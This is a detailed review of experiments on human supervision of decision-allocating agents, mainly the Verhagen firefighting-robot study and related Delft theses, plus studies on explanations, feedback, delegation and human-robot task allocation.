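Asking supervisors for their values beforehand does not necessarily improve an agent's scoring, because the agent can follow their answers exactly and still decide differently from them. In the triage experiment by Van den Bosch and colleagues, the agent used what each participant had said about who should get priority. In the paper's example, the patient is a single, 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness. His symptoms are worth 2 points, enough for a ward bed. If the participant favours patients who are older,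 female, married or working in health care, the agent subtracts 0.8 and sends him home. The values that participants stated had no detectable relation to their decisions, even when they placed patients on their own. The researchers think their simple questions did not make people reflect deeply enough.

Even if the agent predicted moral sensitivity perfectly, its designers would still have to choose the threshold. The survey's comfort ratings don't settle that choice, because people may be comfortable with an agent that decides badly or uneasy about one that decides well. Any threshold also separates similar situations. In the table, the less autonomous agent keeps a rescue with an M of 3.49 but would hand it to the supervisor if M were 0.02 higher. With a lower threshold, the agent would keep fewer decisions that it should hand over, but the supervisor would have more to do, and Verhagen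 and colleagues suspect that people would not like making nearly all the decisions either.

The supervisor may also have too little time to reassign a decision. One game minute lasts six seconds, so someone who thinks about a message for 30 seconds uses up five game minutes of the building's resistance, which adds 0.25 to M in the rescue equation. Van der Waa and colleagues (2020) discuss surgical robots, where the problem is worse. If a patient is bleeding, the surgeon may not have time to catch up on what the robot was doing and then decide, and so may be unable to take the decision back in practice.

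Finally, most people may leave the agent's allocation alone. In the 2025 experiment, the more autonomous agent kept some decisions with a moral sensitivity of 4.2 or more, and participants took back only about 27% of them. In the 2021 hospital study, two experts left patients with the agent without reading its explanations because reading took too long, and one did so to get those patients care sooner. A designer could make the agent wait for the person to approve each allocation, but the person would then have to respond to every message, including those about routine decisions, and the agent would save them much less work.

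## What 72 people did when they could change the agent's allocations

In the 2025 firefighting experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, each of the 72 participants supervised two agents, one after the other. The less autonomous agent gave the participant 70.62% of the decisions, and the more autonomous agent gave 18.58%. The researchers varied how many decisions the agent kept and what it explained, but all participants could reassign decisions throughout.

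### How the experiment worked

The experiment had a 3 × 2 mixed design, with three types of explanation and two agents. Everyone worked with both agents, so the researchers could compare how the same person did with each. Each participant saw only one type of explanation, so there were 24 people per type if the groups were equal.

One group saw only the agent's standard message, a second also saw the chart of feature contributions, and a third saw the message with the picture of possible consequences. The researchers made the chart and the picture look as similar as they could, so any difference between those two groups should come from the content. They also varied the order of the agents, the order of the buildings, and which agent was called Brutus and which Titus. They detected no effect of any of these on the results.

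A session lasted about an hour, with a tutorial and two tasks of up to 15 minutes each. The researchers paused each task after five and ten minutes to ask eight quiz questions, which gave participants a rest that a real supervisor wouldn't get. Some questions also hinted at how the agents worked. For example, the correct answer to one was that Brutus gives a decision to the participant when the predicted sensitivity is above the threshold. At the end, participants said whether they had noticed a difference between the agents and which one they would pick in real life. The researchers interviewed 22 of them about why they had or hadn't intervened.

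Verhagen and colleagues preregistered eight hypotheses. They expected people to prefer the less autonomous agent because people don't see supervising an autonomous agent as collaboration. They also thought that a technical chart or no extra information could lead people to trust the agent too much, while a list of consequences would draw attention to the moral side of a decision.

| Outcome | Prediction | Result |
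|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | Higher in the less autonomous agent | No detectable difference |
| Capacity trust | Lower in the more autonomous agent if it explains consequences | No detectable difference |
| Moral trust | Higher in the less autonomous agent | Confirmed |
| Moral trust | In the more autonomous agent, highest with no extra information and lowest with consequences | No detectable difference |
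| Agreement | Lower with the more autonomous agent when both agents explain consequences | Partly confirmed: lower whatever the agents explained |
| Agreement | Lower with the more autonomous agent if it explains consequences | Partly confirmed: lower with both agents |
| Meaningful human control | Higher over the less autonomous agent | Confirmed |
| Meaningful human control | Higher when the agents explain consequences | No detectable difference |

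### Moral trust and agreement were higher with the less autonomous agent

The scores were not normally distributed, so the researchers compared ranks. For the agreement rate, for example, they ranked all 144 scores (two per participant) and compared each agent's average rank. If the agents made no difference, both averages would be close to 72.5.

| Outcome | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent | Test |
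|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust, mean from 0 to 7 | 5.92 | 5.65 | F = 0.89, p = 0.34 |
| Moral trust, mean from 0 to 7 | 5.81 | 5.44 | F = 9.32, p < 0.005 |
| Agreement rate, average rank | 87.26 | 57.70 | F = 28.63, p < 0.0001 |
| Agreement according to the questionnaire, average rank | 80.44 | 64.56 | F = 7.64, p < 0.01 |
| Control score, mean | 50.58% | 46.90% | F = 4.98, p < 0.05 |

The gap was 0.37 points in moral trust and 0.27 points in capacity trust, in the same direction. Only the gap in moral trust was statistically significant. The researchers did not test whether the two gaps differed from each other, so the results don't establish that autonomy affects only moral trust. Participants also had little reason to doubt either agent's competence. They rescued between 82% and 100% of the victims, and most rescued everyone, with no detectable difference between the agents. Verhagen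 and colleagues think this consistent performance mattered more for capacity trust than the agent's autonomy did.

A participant's control score equals their lowest component score. The lowest component was more often the questionnaire on time pressure, overview and discomfort with the less autonomous agent (26.03% of cases, against 12.16% with the more autonomous one). It was more often the way people intervened with the more autonomous agent (18.92%, against 1.37%). The scoring partly explains this difference in intervention, since never pressing the button earned a perfect score with the less autonomous agent but counted as repeated failures to take a decision back with the more autonomous one. The scoring could also account for a good part of the difference in overall control scores, which was only 3.7 percentage points.

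### Explaining consequences led people to take back more

Participants who saw possible consequences left fewer allocations unchanged. Their agreement rate had an average rank of 59.02, compared with 78.14 for those who saw the chart of features and 80.34 for those who saw neither. The overall effect of explanation was significant (F = 3.81, p < 0.05), as were both comparisons with the consequences group. The size of this effect did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.22).

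Verhagen and colleagues sorted the allocations by whether people left them alone, took them back or handed them over. The share of each depended on the explanation (χ² = 27.90 with 4 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001). People who saw consequences took back more decisions than expected, with a Pearson residual of 3.85, and those who received no extra information took back fewer, with a residual of −2.26. A Pearson residual is the difference between the actual and expected counts, divided by the square root of the expected count.

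The squared residuals add up to χ², and these two contribute about 19.9 of the 27.9. Most of the association therefore comes from take-backs, and a difference in how often people handed decisions over could explain little of it. The published results don't separate the two any further. Neither the paper and its appendix nor Verhagen's 2026 dissertation gives the total number of take-backs and hand-overs, so the rate of each can't be calculated for each agent.

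The association is also weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.086 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Together with χ², that value implies about 1,900 allocations, or roughly 13 per task. The test treats these allocations as independent, but each participant contributed about 26, and someone who takes back one decision is probably more likely to take back others. The very small p-value therefore overstates the certainty. The comparison of agreement rates doesn't have this problem because it uses one score per person for each agent, and there too people intervened more when they saw consequences.

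The effect was clearest for the most morally sensitive decisions. When the more autonomous agent explained consequences, people took back a larger share of its decisions once moral sensitivity rose above 4.1. With the other two explanations, the share stayed flat as sensitivity rose. With the less autonomous agent, which kept no decisions above 3.5, the differences between explanations were modest. These patterns come from an exploratory chart, and the researchers did not test the trend. Each percentage in the chart is based on about 25 decisions on average, but some are based on only 12, so one more take-back would raise them by eight points.

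Neither the chart of features nor the list of consequences detectably changed capacity trust (p = 0.25) or moral trust (p = 0.26). People who saw consequences overrode the agents more but didn't rate them as clearly less capable or less ethical, which is encouraging for designers who want supervisors to step in more often. However, with about 24 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of trust.

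### Why consequences might have this effect

Verhagen and colleagues suggest that seeing consequences reminds people that they are responsible for what happens next. They point to the interviews, in which people gave these reasons for taking decisions back:

| Reason | No extra information | Chart of features | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance and safety | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The agent's capability and alignment | 3 | 3 | 5 |
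| Human control and responsibility | 0 | 4 | 5 |

None of the people who received no extra information mentioned control or responsibility. One of them said "I did not understand how the sensitivity was calculated" and so judged each situation for themselves. Control or responsibility made up 4 of the 9 reasons given by people who saw the chart of features and 5 of the 10 given by people who saw consequences. Yet people who saw the chart did not take back more decisions than those with no extra information. Judging from these few interviews, a feeling of responsibility therefore doesn't explain why people took back more decisions when they saw consequences but not when they saw the chart.

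Another possibility is that the list of consequences made it easier to decide. To decide whether to put out a fire or evacuate first, a supervisor needs to know what could go wrong with each option. The list provides this, while the chart only explains why the situation got its score. The answers to the two questions about moral responsibility could have helped to choose between these accounts, but the researchers report them only as part of the control score, which did not detectably depend on the explanation (p = 0.17).

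The result may also depend on which consequences people see. The researchers wrote the agent's list of consequences. An agent that had to produce its own list during a real fire might leave out the most serious risk or alarm the supervisor with an unlikely one.

### The decisions people left with the agent

With the more autonomous agent, participants took back an average of 26.99% of the decisions with a moral sensitivity of 4.2 to 5.0. According to the researchers' benchmark, they should have taken back all of them. Participants varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29.70 percentage points, so some probably took back almost none of these decisions and others more than half.

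In the interviews, people who had left allocations alone mostly said they trusted the agents and found them competent, predictable and ethical, whichever explanation they had seen. Verhagen and colleagues instead interpret the low figure as a sign that participants "struggled to act upon their assumed responsibility". Both explanations could be true, for different people. A busy person who has watched the robot rescue eight victims without trouble may not think hard about whether to trust it with the ninth.

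The kind of decision may also affect whether people take it back. Whenever nobody knew the number of victims, the recurring choice between searching for victims and fighting the fire scored between 4.2 and 5.0, so it could account for many of the decisions that people failed to take back. A supervisor may find that choice less troubling than deciding whether to send a firefighter after a victim, even at the same score.

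The benchmark is open to dispute because it reflects other people's average comfort, but the researchers reply that it rests on human judgements and was not chosen arbitrarily. They observe that take-backs rose notably from 4.2 onwards among people who saw consequences, which suggests that the value meant something to that group. The flat trends in the other two groups give no sign that 4.2 was a boundary for them.

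They add that a different benchmark would probably not change the results much, because they used it only to score how people intervened. That is right for trust and the agreement rate, which don't use the benchmark. The argument is weaker for the 26.99%, which depends entirely on it. If the boundary were 4.6, for instance, some of the supposed misses would count as correct decisions to leave the agent alone.

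The researchers also interpret the same behaviour in different ways. They count leaving an allocation alone as agreement in the agreement rate, but also as a missed intervention if the more autonomous agent kept a decision that scored 4.5. They treat more overrides as evidence against the more autonomous agent and in favour of explaining consequences. Each reading is reasonable by itself, but an override can't show both that the agent allocated badly and that the explanation worked well unless there is an independent way to tell which decisions people should have taken back. The only such standard in the experiment is the disputed benchmark.

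### Do people prefer to be more involved?

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that their findings demonstrate a preference for more involvement over higher agent autonomy. Verhagen's dissertation abstract uses the more cautious "suggest". The claim is based on the agreement rate, the agreement questionnaire, and what people said when asked to choose an agent.

Participants' stated preferences are the most direct evidence, but they come from only about half of the participants. Although one agent gave people nearly four times as many decisions as the other, only 38 of 72 (52.78%) noticed a difference. Of those 38, 22 (57.89%) preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 (28.95%) preferred the more autonomous one, and 5 (13.16%) had no preference. If the 33 people with a preference had each tossed a coin, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would have come up about 8% of the time. The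 result leans towards the less autonomous agent, but it is weaker than the percentages suggest, and it comes from the people who paid most attention to who was deciding.

The difference in agreement rate is much larger, but some of it may arise because the more autonomous agent gave people more decisions to take back. One could check this by comparing take-backs at the same level of sensitivity. Both agents kept decisions that scored 3.5 or less, and the researchers plot how often people took these back from each agent, but they don't test whether the rates differed.

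The questionnaire is less exposed to this problem, because people reported directly whether they agreed with most of an agent's allocations and felt comfortable with them. They again agreed more with the less autonomous agent, although the effect was about half as large (an effect size of 0.33, compared with 0.63 for the agreement rate). The less autonomous agent's higher agreement rate is also some evidence that people accepted its allocations. It gave people about 71% of the decisions, and anyone who resented the extra work could have handed them over by pressing a button. If many had done so, the agreement rate with this agent would have fallen.

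However, people may have disliked the more autonomous agent because it made sensitive decisions, and not cared how many decisions they made themselves. Both agents kept the least sensitive decisions, but the more autonomous one also kept those with sensitivity between 3.5 and 5.0. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need another agent that gave people about 71% of the decisions regardless of sensitivity. If people preferred that agent too, involvement itself would be a more convincing explanation.

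Verhagen and colleagues also cite the 2021 hospital study by van der Waa and colleagues to support their reading, but it adds only a little evidence because it was very small and its designs differed in many ways.

### How far the results might carry over

The researchers recruited participants from their university and their personal contacts. Of the 72, 68 were under 35 and 67 had at least a bachelor's degree. The paper does not report how many were students. The dissertation describes the participants in its studies as laypeople. Professional firefighters might take back more decisions because they are used to making them, or fewer because they can see that the robot is following guidelines they know.

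Verhagen and colleagues reply that the participants varied in relevant traits, including their willingness to take risks. But on that trait, the middle half of the group fell within one point of each other on a nine-point scale. Their other replies are stronger. They say that running every session in person made a larger and more diverse sample infeasible, but that people who take part in person are likely to be more engaged than people who take part online. They also argue that high stakes and time pressure are common to many settings outside firefighting. The simulation did put participants under time pressure, but its stakes were not real, and people may find it easier to leave a difficult decision with the robot when they know that nobody will be hurt.

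Verhagen adds in the dissertation that the studies mostly involved single interactions of 10 to 15 minutes, too short to show how trust develops. A supervisor who works with the same robot for months might stop checking its allocations, or learn which ones to take back. Verhagen recommends longer studies and tests with professionals, possibly at the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's test sites.

One of the researchers' recommendations still applies even if people have no general preference for involvement. Participants left most of the sensitive decisions where the agent had put them, so a designer who wants people to make those decisions should have the agent assign them to people from the start, rather than rely on people to take them back. The drawback is that time pressure and loss of overview were more often the limiting factor with the less autonomous agent.

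The experiment can't show the effect of adding the option to reassign, because every version included it. Earlier research had found that people place less blame on agents with more autonomy. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that their finding on moral trust went the other way because participants could intervene, and their greater disagreement with the more autonomous agent lowered their moral trust in it. If so, the gap in moral trust between the two agents should shrink or disappear when people can't intervene. Testing that would require running both agents with and without the option to reassign.

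## How people rate explanations when they can reassign decisions

The 2025 firefighting experiment measured trust, agreement and control, but not how satisfied people were with the explanations. Five bachelor's students at Delft had measured this satisfaction in 2024, using the same kind of task. They varied the robot's explanations but let all participants take decisions back.

The robot in these experiments explains its choice of who makes each decision, such as why it will decide about a rescue itself, but not the decisions themselves, such as why it would hold a firefighter back.

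### Five ways to explain an allocation

In the baseline version, the robot's message came with the chart of feature contributions. Each student compared this with one alternative.

Pandeva had the robot end its messages with a general rule, which Pandeva found by putting every possible combination of feature values into the robot's equations and counting how often the result was above the threshold. Some of the rules seem unhelpful. When the robot asks the supervisor to decide about a rescue in a very hot building, with the victim far from the fire source, it adds that moral sensitivity is above the threshold in 30.77% of such cases. This implies that the robot would usually keep such a decision, so the rule is a poor explanation for handing it over.

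Wu's contrastive version kept the chart and also described the smallest change that would have reversed the allocation. Pietroianu (2024), in *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots*, put the content of the chart into sentences. Negrilă (2024), whose thesis has the same title, hid the chart behind an "Extra info" button. Ibanez (2024), in *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, shortened the message each time the same kind of decision came up again. The first message about tactics was a full paragraph, while the last began "Continue or switch to offense?" and gave little more than the sensitivity score.

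Each student compared two groups of 20 people, most of them university students. Each cell in the table lists the alternative first and the baseline second.

| Thesis | Alternative | Capacity trust | Moral trust | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | Contrastive | 5.82 v 5.38, p = 0.029 | 5.39 v 5.05, p = 0.55 | 3.59 v 3.89, p = 0.97 | 0.016 v 0.06, p = 0.092 |
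| Pietroianu | Text | 5.89 v 5.37, no test | 5.73 v 5.05, no test | 4.08 v 3.89, no test | 0.08 v 0.06, no test |
| Ibanez | Adaptive | 5.53 v 5.38, p = 0.68 | 5.73 v 5.32, p = 0.75 | 3.82 v 3.89, p = 0.73 | 0.029 v 0.06, p = 0.25 |
| Pandeva | General rule | p = 0.42 | p = 0.32 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.33 |
| Negrilă | On demand | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

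Pietroianu and Ibanez define the disagreement rate as interventions divided by all allocations.

Contrastive explanations produced the only significant result, higher capacity trust, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Wu expected trust and satisfaction to rise and tested satisfaction only for an increase, so a fall of 0.30 points has a p-value of 0.97. Two-sided t-tests on the published averages and standard deviations give p-values of about 0.06 for both satisfaction and capacity trust. The evidence that contrastive explanations lowered satisfaction is therefore about as strong as the evidence that they raised capacity trust, and neither is conclusive.

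Wu also appears to have used Wilcoxon tests for paired measurements, although the two groups consisted of different people. For the disagreement rate, Wu reports W = 11 and p = 0.092. In the usual test for two separate groups of 20, W would be around 200 if the groups did not differ, and W = 11 would give a p-value far below 0.092.

People were less satisfied, yet they took back fewer decisions. Wu suggests they were less satisfied because they now understood the robot's decisions and liked them less, but one would then expect them to take back more. Some participants also complained that the robot's messages arrived too slowly, which is unrelated to the content of the explanations.

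The text version had the largest gap in capacity trust, and a t-test on Pietroianu's published figures would give about p = 0.03. But 14 of the 20 people who read text had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 3 of the 20 who saw the chart, and the text readers were also more inclined to trust technology in general. Pietroianu acknowledges both differences, and either could explain the gap.

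Pietroianu and Wu also interpret the disagreement rate in opposite ways. Wu thinks a lower rate may reflect better understanding of the robot, while Pietroianu sees a higher rate as a sign that people were paying attention and thinking critically. As in the 2025 experiment, the rate alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

### One baseline group for several theses

The baseline figures in the theses by Wu, Pietroianu and Ibanez are almost identical except for average moral trust, which is 5.05 in Wu's and Pietroianu's and 5.32 in Ibanez's. Leaving out one person who scored 0 from a group of 20 would explain the difference, since it raises the average to 5.05 × 20/19 = 5.32. Pietroianu reports a lowest score of 0. That score may belong to someone who answered "does not fit" to all eight moral items, in which case it would not indicate distrust. Leaving this person out would shrink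 the gap in moral trust between text and chart from 0.68 points to about 0.41.

Pandeva's baseline group has the same mix of gender, age and gaming experience as Pietroianu's, and Pietroianu mentions collecting the baseline data first because other studies were going to use them. The five theses therefore probably share one baseline group, which would make the total about 120 people (20 in the baseline and 100 in the alternatives) rather than 200.

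Sharing a baseline group saves a lot of work, but an unusual group would skew all five comparisons in the same direction. The three alternatives with published averages all scored higher than the baseline on capacity trust. Those explanations may have been better, or the 20 people in the baseline group may have been a little harder to impress. Reusing the group also casts doubt on the random assignment that Wu and Ibanez describe, since new participants could not have been assigned to a group that had already finished.

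The four students who tested for differences ran a total of 16 tests on these outcomes and found one significant result. If none of the explanations had any effect, chance alone would produce an average of 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 significant results.

### Why the theses could miss a difference

People rarely intervened. Pietroianu counted an average of 0.80 interventions per session with the chart (the baseline) and 1.10 with text, out of roughly 13 allocations. The median was 0 in both groups, so at least 11 of the 20 people in each never intervened. The baseline group intervened 16 times in total, and one person accounted for up to three of these.

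With so few interventions, even a large relative change can go undetected. The disagreement rate was less than half the baseline with Ibanez's adaptive explanations and about a quarter of it with Wu's contrastive ones, but neither difference was significant. In Wu's case, the comparison is between about 4 interventions and 16, so two or three different participants could have changed the result.

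People probably intervened so little partly because of the robot's threshold. Ibanez gives it as 4.1, close to the survey benchmark of 4.2, so the robot kept few decisions that the average person would want to take back. That is good design, but it makes it hard to study how explanations affect take-backs. Negrilă's poster recommends a higher threshold for future studies, like the 5.0 used for one agent in the 2025 experiment, where explaining consequences did affect take-backs.

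High satisfaction with the chart also made improvements hard to detect. The baseline group rated its explanations 3.89 out of 5, so an alternative could gain at most 1.11 points. With 20 people per group and ratings this spread out, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a point. An alternative would have had to average about 4.4 to be reliably distinguishable from the chart, which was unlikely for one that put the same information into sentences.

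Ibanez and Pandeva both suspect that their baseline was already too informative, and Ibanez proposes comparing against a message without the chart. Both also think that the robot's steady, competent behaviour may have shaped people's trust more than its explanations did. Many of Ibanez's participants may barely have seen the difference between the versions, because the shortest messages appeared only after the same kind of decision had come up six times, and each session had about 13 allocations spread over four kinds of decision.

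The null results are therefore some evidence against large effects on satisfaction, but all five students' studies could easily have missed a change of a quarter of a point. The results are also weak evidence about professional firefighters, who might want different things from an explanation than a 21-year-old student does.

### When satisfaction barely differs but delegation does

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025, *Assessing Policy Updates*) ran a larger test in which people had to decide whether to delegate, and analysed data from 280 participants recruited online. Each participant trained an agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. They watched it play, corrected its moves and then received an updated agent, which could be better or worse than the previous one. They repeated this five times. At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent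 would play one more round, with a bonus that depended on the score.

The researchers varied how they showed participants what an update had changed. One group saw the old and new agents side by side on the board where they had just given corrections. Another saw both agents on a random board, and a third saw them on the board where the agents' scores differed most. People in these three groups could reject an update. A control group only read that the agent had changed, and had to accept every update. All four groups could choose whether to hand over the final round, so the experiment did not vary that option.

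| Outcome | Same board | Random board | Board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction with the explanations | 4.98 | 4.61 | 4.90 |
| Average rating for "helped me see how my feedback changed the agent's behavior" | 5.06 | 4.47 | 4.55 |

Average overall satisfaction did not differ significantly. Participants were most likely to delegate the final round if they had seen the boards with the largest difference. The evidence for this is moderate because the difference in delegation was significant compared with the random board (p = 0.02) but not with the same board (p = 0.068) or the control group (p = 0.078), and all three tests were one-sided.

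The evidence is clearer that the displays affected how well people judged the agent. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose the better agent 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the same board did so only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. The agent had often improved on that board, and they could not see that it had become worse elsewhere.

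Delegating more often is only good if the agent makes good decisions. Among people who had seen the largest differences, those who delegated had trained better agents than those who played the last round themselves (p = 0.006). Solomon and colleagues did not find this pattern in the other groups, but they don't report a test of whether the pattern differed between groups.

Satisfaction scores would have given a designer no reason to choose the most informative display. If anything, the designer would have picked the same board, which people rated highest for showing what their feedback had done. That rating was fair, since the display did show this, but people needed other information to decide whether to let the agent play.

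Even when group averages are similar, satisfaction could still be related to delegation within each group, with more satisfied people delegating more. But the similar averages show that two explanations can be about equally satisfying while one is much better at exposing a bad agent. Satisfaction scores are useful for finding explanations that people can't follow or don't want to read. To learn whether an explanation helps people delegate well, researchers have to look at what people delegate and how good the agent is at it.

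These explanations covered how the agent makes decisions when it plays. The participants themselves chose which decisions to hand to the agent, so nobody had to explain that allocation to them.

### Explaining why someone got a task

Few researchers besides the Delft group have studied explanations of allocations. Lavender, Abuhaimed and Sen (2024), in *Effects of Explanation Types on User Satisfaction and Performance in Human-agent Teams*, paired online workers with an agent they had never worked with. The agent divided the tasks between itself and the worker over several rounds while it learned what each was good at. The researchers varied whether the agent explained an allocation by strengths or weaknesses, and studied how this related to people's satisfaction, motivation and performance.

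An explanation like this can be a comment on the person's own ability. Someone told they got a task because they are good at it may rate the explanation highly because it is flattering. The firefighting robot's explanations avoid this problem because they refer only to the situation, not to the supervisor's skill.

In *Why Didn't You Allocate This Task to Them?* (Zahedi and colleagues, 2024), a system divides tasks among several people, and anyone who disagrees can propose a different division. The system then explains why its division is better than the proposed one. Most participants found the original allocation fair, and those who didn't found the explanations convincing and easy to understand. Proposing a different division gives people less control than reassigning a decision, because the system doesn't have to adopt the proposal. The result still suggests that people can be happy with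 an explanation that rejects their proposal, at least if it addresses that proposal directly. The experiment didn't establish whether they would have been happier if they could have changed the allocation.

Researchers studying explanations of decisions have more often looked at whether people delegate. The working paper *Please Take Over* found that estate agents were more inclined to hand apartment valuations to an AI system when its workings were explainable. In *Delegation of Purchasing Tasks*, Deng, Li and Zhang (2024) registered a plan for an online shopping experiment with 1,000 to 1,500 adults. They planned to vary whether an AI agent explains itself and whether it seems human, and to compare the trust people report with how they act towards the agent in a trust game. Neither design varies whether people can reassign a decision after reading the explanation.

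### Does being able to act change the rating?

Letting supervisors reassign decisions could raise or lower their ratings of explanations. If a supervisor can't change who decides, an explanation of the allocation has little practical use, so adding a button to reassign decisions should raise ratings on a scale that measures usefulness. But the button also gives supervisors a reason to read closely, and they may notice gaps in the explanation that they would otherwise have overlooked.

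*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing how people rate explanations when they can reassign decisions. It reports two online experiments with 180 people each. Participants imagined sorting their boss's email and reviewed 20 messages that a model had labelled as being about hockey or baseball. Half saw an explanation, which was the three words that had most influenced the label. The researchers also varied the feedback participants could give. Some could give none, some confirmed or corrected each label, and some supplied the three words they thought the model should use.

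In the first experiment, the model was correct about 76% of the time. The table shows the share of people who agreed they would feel frustrated using the model.

| What people could do | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 73% |
| Confirm or correct the label | 27% | 62% |
| Supply the important words | 23% | 48% |

The most frustrated people were those who saw an explanation and couldn't act on it. But explanations increased frustration whether or not people could respond, so the table doesn't support the conclusion that explanations are frustrating because people can't act on them. Letting people give feedback by supplying words lowered the share who were frustrated by 25 percentage points among those who saw explanations, and by 27 among those who didn't. Explanation and feedback each had a clear effect (p < 0.001), but there was no sign that one changed the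 effect of the other (F = 0.06).

The comments suggest that the explanations frustrated participants because they showed that the model was poor. One participant wrote, "I don't think it highlighted the best words in many cases". Clearly explaining how the firefighting robot scores a situation could disappoint a supervisor in the same way.

In the second experiment, the model was right about 94% of the time, and neither explanations nor feedback had a detectable effect on frustration. This time, the effect of feedback on trust depended on whether people saw an explanation (p = 0.004). Without explanations, people trusted the model less if they had to supply words as feedback than if they could give no feedback. With explanations, people who supplied words tended to trust the model more, but the difference was not significant. Smith-Renner and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't ask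 for detailed feedback without giving an explanation. The same advice might apply to a reassign button, since a supervisor who has to judge an allocation without knowing the reason for it is in a similar position.

Participants in both experiments wanted to be able to give feedback, rating its importance at 6.4 and 6.3 out of 7, whichever version they had used. In the first experiment, participants were less frustrated when they could give feedback, even though the model did not improve during the session and they knew it would use their feedback only afterwards.

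It is uncertain how far this carries over to reassigning decisions. People in the feedback groups had to respond to every message, whereas a supervisor can choose not to reassign anything. Correcting a model is also meant to improve its later answers, while taking a decision back determines who makes that decision and may not change the agent. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked about frustration with the model, trust in it and willingness to use it, but didn't ask people to rate the explanations. A participant who thought the highlighted words explained a bad model clearly had no way to record that.

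## What changes when the person, and not the agent, controls the allocation

In the firefighting experiments, the robot always made the first allocation and the supervisor could change it. Researchers studying factory work have varied who makes the first allocation, with conflicting results. In two experiments led by Alina Tausch, people were more satisfied when they had a say in dividing the work between themselves and a robot, but in an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people preferred to leave the division to the robot. *Learning task sharing in human robot interaction*, a 2022 EAPRIL project description, noted that earlier research had not clearly shown whether workers prefer a fixed allocation or one they can change.

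### Dividing the work themselves

In *The best task allocation process is to decide on one's own*, Tausch and Kluge (2020) asked people online to imagine making lollipops alongside a robot. The work had eight steps, and the robot could do all of them except pressing a ball of hot sugar into each mould. The robot divided the steps for 52 participants, a management unit divided them for 49, and the other 50 participants divided the steps themselves. The first two groups received the same fixed allocation, with four steps for the person and four for the robot. Everyone then read that the day's output had been 10,000 lollipops.

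People who divided the steps themselves gave higher ratings on every outcome. The table shows how many points higher their average was than each other group's.

| Outcome | Compared with allocation by the robot | Compared with allocation by management |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.34 | 1.47 |
| Task identity (the sense of doing a whole piece of work) | 1.19 | 1.04 |
| Satisfaction with how the allocation came about | 0.93 | 1.06 |
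| Satisfaction with the allocation itself | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| Satisfaction with the day's output | 0.60 | 0.82 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The last row is the most surprising, because the output was identical and nobody knew whether 10,000 was a lot.

However, the groups differed in which steps they did as well as in who allocated them. People who chose for themselves took on an average of about 3.5 steps, including the compulsory one, and could avoid any others they disliked. Some of their satisfaction may therefore come from having a lighter or more pleasant set of steps. Tausch and Kluge found no effect of the chosen steps on satisfaction, but the 50 participants chose 37 different combinations, so an effect would have been hard to detect. A cleaner test would have the robot assign each person the steps that someone in the other group had chosen.

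Satisfaction did not differ between people whose steps the robot allocated and those whose steps management allocated. About 40% of the robot's group said afterwards that the company had allocated the steps, so many of them may not have thought of it as the robot's decision. In these two groups, people were more satisfied with the process if they trusted whoever allocated the steps and thought the criteria appropriate. These two ratings together accounted for 48% of the variation in their satisfaction. The researchers did not measure trust among people who allocated the steps themselves, so the experiment can't show whether controlling the allocation changes trust in the robot.

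In a laboratory study, Tausch, Peifer and colleagues (2022), in *Human–robot interaction*, had 87 people manufacture goods with a robot. Either a support system allocated the tasks, the participant could revise the system's allocation, or the participant allocated the tasks. Participants had more autonomy, felt more in control of the process and put in more mental effort when they allocated the tasks themselves. They appeared to be less satisfied with the process when they had no influence. When the system was involved, their satisfaction also depended on how much they trusted it. The abstract gives no effect sizes, but Tausch (2021), in *Task Allocation in Human-Robot Interaction*, a dissertation that includes this experiment, describes the effects as medium to large.

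### Leaving the allocation to the robot

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) asked 24 people to each assemble a Lego model with a robot and an assistant played by one of the researchers. The team had to fetch and inspect each of eight kits of parts, then build it within ten minutes of the start of fetching. This made 16 jobs, one fetching and one building job per kit. The robot could only fetch, and no two workers could use the same station at once.

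Every participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order. In one, the participant allocated all the jobs. In another, the participant chose their own jobs and the robot allocated the rest. In the third, the robot allocated all the jobs. The robot always decided the order of the jobs, and participants could not change its allocation in any of the arrangements.

| Who allocated | Planning (seconds) | Assembly (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
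|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |
| Both | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| The participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |

The team was fastest when the robot allocated everything. When participants allocated everything instead, planning took 285 seconds longer and assembly took 62 seconds longer. Each participant planned for the whole team only once, so practice might have narrowed the gap.

Participants were more willing to work with the robot again when it allocated the tasks than when they shared the allocation or did it all themselves (p < 0.001 for both). Gombolay and colleagues had expected sharing to be the favourite. Participants also rated the team's performance and collaboration more highly when the robot allocated, but they did not rate the robot as significantly more trustworthy. With 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest change in trust, but it is another case in which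 people's preferences about authority shifted without a detectable shift in trust.

Not all participants shared this preference. One wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Others suggested an option none of them had, in which the robot would assign the jobs but people could override it if they became bored or overwhelmed.

### Why the results conflict

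In the conference version of the Lego paper, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2014) conclude that workers would rather belong to an efficient team than have a role in scheduling, if keeping that role makes them less efficient. This explanation would also fit the lollipop experiment, where output was the same whoever controlled the allocation.

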